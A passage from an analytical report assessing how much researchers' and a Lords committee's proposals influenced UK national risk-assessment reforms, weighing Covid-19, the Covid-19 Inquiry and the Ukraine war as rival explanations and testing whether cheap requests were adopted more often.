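The claim of "significant influence" on a European Commission white paper about artificial intelligence is weaker. The case study describes two written submissions and extensive discussions with the Commission's expert group, but the supporting evidence it lists is a copy of the researchers' advice, which proves only that they sent it. A passage in the white paper that followed one of their unusual recommendations would have been much better evidence.

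Six of the twelve items of evidence are testimonials. Lord Browne gave one as vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which had worked with the centre, and he was also a visiting researcher at the centre. People who work closely with a group often know the most about its influence, but they also have reasons to judge it generously.

The university's case study does not mention the national risk register or the NSRA. Its summary claims a change in "the conduct of risk-assessments", but in the detailed account this seems to refer to checks that AI developers make before publishing research. The case study is therefore not evidence that the centre deserves credit for the changes the Cabinet Office announced in 2022.

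### Covid-19, the Inquiry and the war

Covid-19 could also explain nearly every British change credited to the proposals. Lord Arbuthnot opened the House of Lords (2023) debate on his committee's report by comparing the forecast of up to 100 deaths with a toll of some 211,000. In its 2022 reply to the report, the Cabinet Office credited many of the improvements to lessons it had learned from emergencies and to a National Audit Office report on preparedness for the pandemic. It also mentioned three other reviews of how the government managed risks and crises.

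Ord and colleagues had expected the pandemic to create a brief opportunity. They compared the public's will to prevent another disaster to an immune response that would fade, and wanted ministers to act before it did. Covid-19 is a good explanation for why the government was willing to change the system, but a weaker one for the particular changes, for which the government needed advice. A pandemic was already at the top of the register, so a five-year horizon would not have helped anyone to foresee one, and a virus gives officials no reason to assess organised crime separately from floods.

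The Covid-19 Inquiry is a more plausible rival explanation for the later changes than for the early ones. Its chair, Baroness Hallett, published her first report in July 2024, too late to affect the time horizon or the decision to separate chronic risks. That month the prime minister set up a single Cabinet committee for resilience, as she had recommended, and the UK Government announced a review of national resilience, which it called "a direct and immediate response" to her report.

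The Inquiry could also revive older proposals. In its January 2025 reply, the government promised to pilot the Academy's preparedness matrix by 2026, about four years after the Academy proposed it. The Academy deserves credit for the design, and the Inquiry for making ministers return to it. The pilot may be behind schedule, because the Cabinet Office's July 2026 progress entry on the NSRA describes a review of the method but no pilot. The Inquiry may also have helped revive the Lords committee's proposals. It published the government's 2022 reply to the committee among its evidence, so it had access to the committee's recommendations.

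In 2022 the government chose to wait for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry to report before deciding on the Lords committee's proposed independent office. In the Inquiry's *Chairs statement M1* (2024), Hallett described the creation of a single independent body as her most important recommendation, but ministers still refused. The think tank's failure to get such a body is therefore weak evidence about the quality of its argument, since even a public inquiry into one of the country's worst disasters could not get one.

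The war in Ukraine does not explain the changes in method well. The Cabinet Office announced the longer horizon and the separate treatment of chronic risks only three weeks after Russia's invasion, at the end of a review that had begun the year before. It also kept the two-year horizon for malicious acts, the risks that a war should have affected most. The war probably does explain much of the later attention to energy supplies, sabotage and home defence, and the UK Government (2023) listed the invasion first among the events since its 2020 register.

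The war may even have made the reformers' task harder. Ginns told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy in March 2023 that national security could crowd out other risks. He pointed out that the government's 2021 security review had stressed unlikely, high-impact events, but the version it had just published did not mention them.

### Whether cheap changes did better

It is natural to expect governments to take up changes of method more often than new posts, institutions and budgets. Officials can rewrite a scoring guide without asking the Treasury for money or Parliament for a law. The 34 graded requests from Ord and colleagues and the Lords committee of 2021 allow a rough test:

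| Type of request | Total | Adopted | Adapted | Acknowledged | Declined or unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods, training and publication | 10 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Posts, bodies and budgets | 17 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Legal duties, powers and other policies | 7 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

The government adopted or adapted 80% of the requests about methods and 76% of those for posts, bodies and budgets. One more success in the second group would have put it ahead. The counts give almost no support to the hypothesis that cost matters, but they can't establish that cost is irrelevant, because some requests overlap, a few could fit another category, and "adapted" covers a wide range of outcomes.

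In 2022 the Cabinet Office rejected outright only two of the Lords recommendations, both of which would have imposed costs on somebody. One was a legal duty on infrastructure operators to publish audited continuity plans, and the other was payments to volunteers who miss work during an emergency.

The main exceptions are in artificial intelligence and biosecurity, which ChatGPT and Covid-19 had made urgent. The government adopted or adapted all seven requests in these areas that included a price, and often spent far more than the reformers had asked for. But it declined to adopt an official definition of lethal autonomous weapons, even though this would have cost almost nothing.

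The request for several scenarios per risk is another exception, because it is a change of method that ministers have repeatedly supported. In March 2022 the Cabinet Office agreed to include several scenarios in the NSRA where they would reduce uncertainty. In January 2025 the UK Government said that departments already wrote them and promised to make them more prominent. Eighteen months later the Cabinet Office was still reviewing how to use them.

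The independence a request called for predicts the British government's response better than the request's cost does. Six of the 34 requests would have given people outside the ordinary departments authority over ministers' plans or a formal role in checking them. The government declined three: the power to hold ministers to account, the extreme risks institute and the Lords committee's independent office. It adapted the other three (the Chief Risk Officer, the oversight committee and the expert audits) by weakening that authority or independence.

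New Zealand's record does not fit the hypothesis about cost either. Boyd and Wilson asked its government to explain the assumptions behind its register and to list possible protective measures. Both would be cheap, but the government has not answered. In the United States, Congress dropped the requirement for an unclassified assessment, which was also inexpensive, but kept the new legal duty to carry out the assessment. Congress can impose duties on an executive it does not control. In Britain and New Zealand, Parliament would have to create an independent critic, and the ministers who would have to accept one usually lead the parliamentary majority.
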